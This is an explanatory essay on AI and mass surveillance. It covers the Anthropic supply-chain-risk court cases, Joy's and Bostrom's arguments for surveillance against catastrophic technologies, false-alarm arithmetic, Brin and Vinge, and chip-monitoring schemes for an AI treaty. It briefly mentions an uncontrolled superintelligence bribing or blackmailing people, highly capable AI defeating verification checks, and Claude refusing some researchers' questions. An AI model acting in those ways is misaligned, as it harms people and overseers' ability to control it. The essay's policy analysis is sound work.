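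President Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic. On March 3 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which barred its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts disagreed.

In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of them. She called it "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Arab News' *US judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*. The government had argued that it acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, and that the company's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation.

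On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law doesn't require a supplier to have bad intentions, and that Hegseth's fears were reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's model after it was deployed. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

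Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so only one of the two designations stood.

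Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance, not whether the government may use AI for it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, welcomed the California decision but thought it did little about the larger problem. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he argues that Congress has left Americans' privacy to depend on private negotiations between the military and AI companies. He seems right, because one company's refusal protects people only until the government finds another supplier, and the government can use open-weight models without a supplier's continuing permission.

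### What would a singularity add?

All of this happened without superintelligence. Simple rules produced many of the alerts in Xinjiang, and the deanonymization tests used models that anyone could pay to use. If AI stopped improving, agencies and companies could still apply existing systems to far more of the data they already hold.

A singularity could make the last step, action, as easy as the others. A government that identifies a million critics today still needs officials to question and arrest them, and officials get tired, take bribes and sometimes refuse. Machines that could do this work would remove one of the oldest limits on tyranny. Old records would also become more revealing, because people decide what to post based on what others can learn from it now, and analysis by more capable AI might reveal more. Laws would fall even further behind, since even at today's pace of change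 Congress has not closed the data-broker gap since *Carpenter*.

The watcher might also be a superintelligence that nobody controls. It would have its own uses for personal data, such as working out whom it could bribe or blackmail.

But even a superintelligent AI can't recover information that nobody recorded. A better model would probably find more than 3% of the Reddit users who had mentioned a single film in both places, but if thousands of people mention the same film and reveal nothing else, even a perfect model can only guess among them. Limiting what companies and governments collect, and how long they keep it, would therefore still protect people from a superintelligent AI. Limits on what people may infer from the data are harder to enforce, because anyone with a copy and a good enough model can break them in private.

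## Would controlling dangerous technology require mass surveillance?

Limits on collecting data would protect privacy, but some writers fear that new technology will force governments to collect far more of it. If a few people could one day kill millions with something they made in a college laboratory, punishing them afterwards would be little use. The police would have to stop them beforehand, and since nobody would know who they were, that might mean watching everyone.

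### Joy's call to give up some research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this problem famous with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) was most afraid of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, because their products might be able to copy themselves. An engineered germ, for example, can keep spreading after its release, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and, in practice, a government. Joy thought that with the new technologies, which companies were developing for profit, knowledge alone might eventually be enough to cause mass destruction.

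Joy doubted that defenses would work. Drexler had proposed protecting the living world with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy thought it might attack the life it was supposed to protect. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. Vinge thought such bans were futile, but Joy took hope from the American decision to give up biological weapons.

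Joy admitted that somebody would have to check for forbidden work. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. He expected strong resistance to the "loss of privacy and freedom of action". Checking is hardest when forbidden work looks like legitimate work. A laboratory developing a weapon may look much like one developing a vaccine, whereas an atomic test leaves radioactivity that other countries can detect.

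The 1972 treaty on biological weapons was a poor model for Joy's plan. It has never had inspectors, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to break it in secret. The Register (2000) said at the time that Joy's plan didn't seem very practical. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropians, was harsher in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, where he called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

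Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. But he thought that giving up whole fields would deny people treatments for cancer and drive the research underground, where terrorists might end up with most of the expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" limits, such as agreeing not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or requiring self-copying machines to get their copying instructions from a secure central server.

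Kurzweil also wanted "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations". He and Joy disagreed about how much research to stop, but both expected more monitoring. Kurzweil took some comfort from the record of computer viruses, which he said did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers did good. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because people can restore a wiped computer from a backup.

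### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* turned this worry into a general argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back after drawing it.

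Suppose anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments couldn't keep such a simple method secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal in the world, so cities would survive only if nobody wanted to destroy them.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is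 true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability, and they differ in how much surveillance would help.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | nuclear bombs from household materials | yes, and perhaps nothing else would |
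| 2a | powerful states have strong reasons to cause it | nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | probably not, and it might make matters worse |
| 2b | a great many people each do slight harm that adds up | a much more severe form of global warming | seldom, because governments can punish polluters afterwards |
| 0 | people cause it by accident | a physics experiment that destroys the planet | no, because nobody is plotting anything |

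Only the first type is a strong reason to watch everyone. Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a real-world example of type 2a, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe machine and losing to a more reckless rival. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this. The singularity would strengthen the case for mass surveillance mainly if superhuman research led to a weapon that anyone could make.

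### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom considers other remedies for type 1 and finds them weak. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though he favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would also achieve little. If 8,000 people were willing to destroy civilization and persuasion halved that number, it would prevent disaster only if the destruction took between 4,000 and 8,000 people. He suggests that halving the number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

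That leaves "preventive policing", which means catching people while they are still preparing. In his most extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. If software detects something suspicious in the pictures or sound, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" looks at the video and can question the wearer or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and people and software watch the officers for abuse.

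Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For today's population of 8.3 billion, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of what the tags would cost now. But software has already made watching people far cheaper, so money probably won't be the main obstacle for long.

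He also argues that governments might have to build a surveillance system before they need it. Someone could publish instructions for a dangerous technology tomorrow, leaving only hours or days to respond, while a reliable system would take years to build. One option is to build it early and leave most of it switched off.

### How many innocent people would it accuse?

False alarms are already common when software searches camera recordings. They would be a far bigger problem here because plotters are so rare. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the penalty. One in a million is 8,300 people worldwide. The table covers a hypothetical system that, over a year, identifies 99% of them and wrongly accuses some share of everyone else.

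| Share of innocent people accused | Innocent people accused | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 million | about 10,100 |
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | about 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | about 101 |
| 0.001% | 83,000 | about 10 |

Bostrom suggests that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require the accuracy in the third row, one false accusation a year for every 10,000 people. Tags would make this accuracy harder to achieve because their software would assess people continuously. If it assessed each wearer once every waking hour, or about 5,800 times a year, it could make only one false accusation in 58 million assessments.

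Officers could clear up many false alarms by looking at the video and talking to the wearer, so an alarm need not lead to jail. But in every row of the table, 83 plotters stay free. The system could catch more of them by treating weaker evidence as suspicious, but it would then accuse more innocent people. It would have failed at its main task if each of the 83 destroyed a city, or if it missed even one plotter who could destroy the world.

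The number of plotters is a guess, and Brewer (2022) disputes it in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only one person in a hundred million does, there is less reason to watch everyone, and a larger share of accusations would be false. The system in the third row would accuse about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter it caught. Brewer concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't currently a good idea.

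### Could anyone switch it off?

Bostrom says only that the hypothesis gives one reason in favor of the panopticon, which people should weigh against other reasons. He doesn't claim that it would be worth having overall. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, was a little sloppy on this point, as its author admitted when a commenter raised it. Bostrom also warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else cautious and conventional. He calls a system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism".

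He answers that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. This argument has some merit, since the US government secretly began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk after the attacks of September 2001. But Congress ended that program in 2015, after Edward Snowden leaked secret files to journalists, which would have been very difficult if the government had required him to wear a camera.

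Tyrannies have usually ended because people rebelled, officials refused orders or foreign armies won. The panopticon would make rebellion very difficult, and machines could replace the officials. Bostrom's remedy for type 2a is a global authority strong enough to restrain any country, which would remove the foreign armies too. He acknowledges that if the wrong people captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". If the chance of this were one in 200 each year, it would add up to about 39% over a century.

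This seems to me a stronger objection than false alarms, which better software could reduce. Bostrom's definition of devastation adds to the problem because it includes the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people. That would be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors might rebuild, whereas people might never recover from a tyranny with total surveillance. The panopticon therefore looks worth the risk only against weapons that could kill nearly everybody, and only if there were strong evidence that such weapons were close.

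Surveillance might create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant share of those who would destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, formed in a democracy. Still, the possibility is a reason not to assume that the number of plotters would stay the same once the tags were in use.

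Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the ones that could destroy civilization and avoid developing them. This would help governments restrict a few lines of research instead of watching everybody. But a good map would also help terrorists find those technologies.

### Watching the watchers

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin accepted that cameras would spread everywhere. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street, one where only the police can watch and another where anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city, because people can hold the powerful to account if they can watch the powerful in return.

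Mutual transparency would make secret abuse harder, but it wouldn't give people equal power. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that a police officer who learns your name can do much more with it than you can do with the officer's. Brin's plan is also badly suited to a type 1 weapon, since anyone who watched someone making it on camera could learn to make it too.

Vinge had worried about surveillance since his novella *True Names* (1981), in which hackers hide their real identities because anyone who learns a hacker's identity gains power over him. Federal agents identify one hacker and force him to work for them. The deanonymization tools of 2026 have made such identification much easier.

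Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in 2025, in a world of wearable computers and sensors in almost everything. According to a report relayed by Boing Boing (2006), he presented it at that year's Computers, Freedom and Privacy conference and spoke of a "great conspiracy against human freedom" that needs no conspirators, because the police, tax collectors and copyright owners each have their own reasons to want control of people's hardware. In his scenario, they get it through the Secure Hardware Environment, which reserves a small part of every chip for regulators. Nobody has to confiscate the old chips, because people replace them anyway. The Guardian's *Big Brother takes a controlling interest in chips* (2006) described the result as more invasive than anything Orwell had imagined.

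By 2010 Vinge was more hopeful. In notes for a talk, he described technology as a race between "Breakers" and "Makers", in which the Breakers have an advantage because breaking things is easier (Vinge, 2010). He thought that huge numbers of well-meaning people, connected by networks and paying attention to small details, might be the only force able to give the Makers an edge. His main example was Wikipedia, which had survived vandalism better than he would have expected. However, nobody can undo the release of a virus the way an editor can restore a vandalized page in seconds.

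Another approach is to let investigators learn the answer to one question and nothing else. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives, for example, doesn't reveal what else is in the bag. Andrew Trask and colleagues developed the general idea, called structured transparency, in a 2020 paper. With suitable cryptography, organizations that each hold part of the data can compute an answer together without seeing one another's parts. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems to run only with permission from several independent parties.

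This method could greatly reduce the harm from curious officials and stolen databases. But cryptography doesn't ensure that the questions are fair. A government could use the method to find out who had attended a protest if it controlled all the parties whose permission it needed. The method also works best when investigators know exactly what they are looking for, which they may not if the danger is a new invention.

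### Watching chips instead of people

Some dangers can be controlled with much narrower monitoring. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that other people wouldn't need their own machines. This approach works when a weapon depends on something scarce, but it would be useless against one made from common materials such as glass and batteries. The most advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialized chips, so people who want to limit AI have focused on those.

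*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training but let people keep using existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would therefore have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). One method is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. This would hamper training much more than inference, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a small group of chips can answer a user's question on its own. Inspectors could also measure a data center's power use, heat and network traffic from outside.

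*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because secret data centers are hard to detect. Tracking chips doesn't require inspectors to know what any particular person says or does. Governments already monitor some private businesses closely. The United States, for example, keeps resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants. Monitoring would become much more intrusive if inspectors wanted to know how people use permitted AI, because they would have to scan conversations that often contain medical and personal secrets.

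The plan does resemble Vinge's Secure Hardware Environment, because regulators could restrict how a chip operates. The treaty is aimed at AI chips, while Vinge imagined controls on every chip, but a government that could control AI chips might be tempted to extend that control to other chips.

Chip monitoring could fail if a country refused to join or hid chips it already owned, or if developers found ways to train a model across many small sites with slow connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that highly capable AI can't defeat, which is a reason to set them up before such AI exists.

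Better algorithms are the biggest threat to privacy. If the computing power needed for training fell at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Tadepalli estimated for AI efficiency, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in five years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors can't detect ideas by their electricity use or heat, so they might have to question researchers and read their messages. If they failed to stop the research, they would eventually have to search for about a hundred chips, which could be in a small office or a garage.
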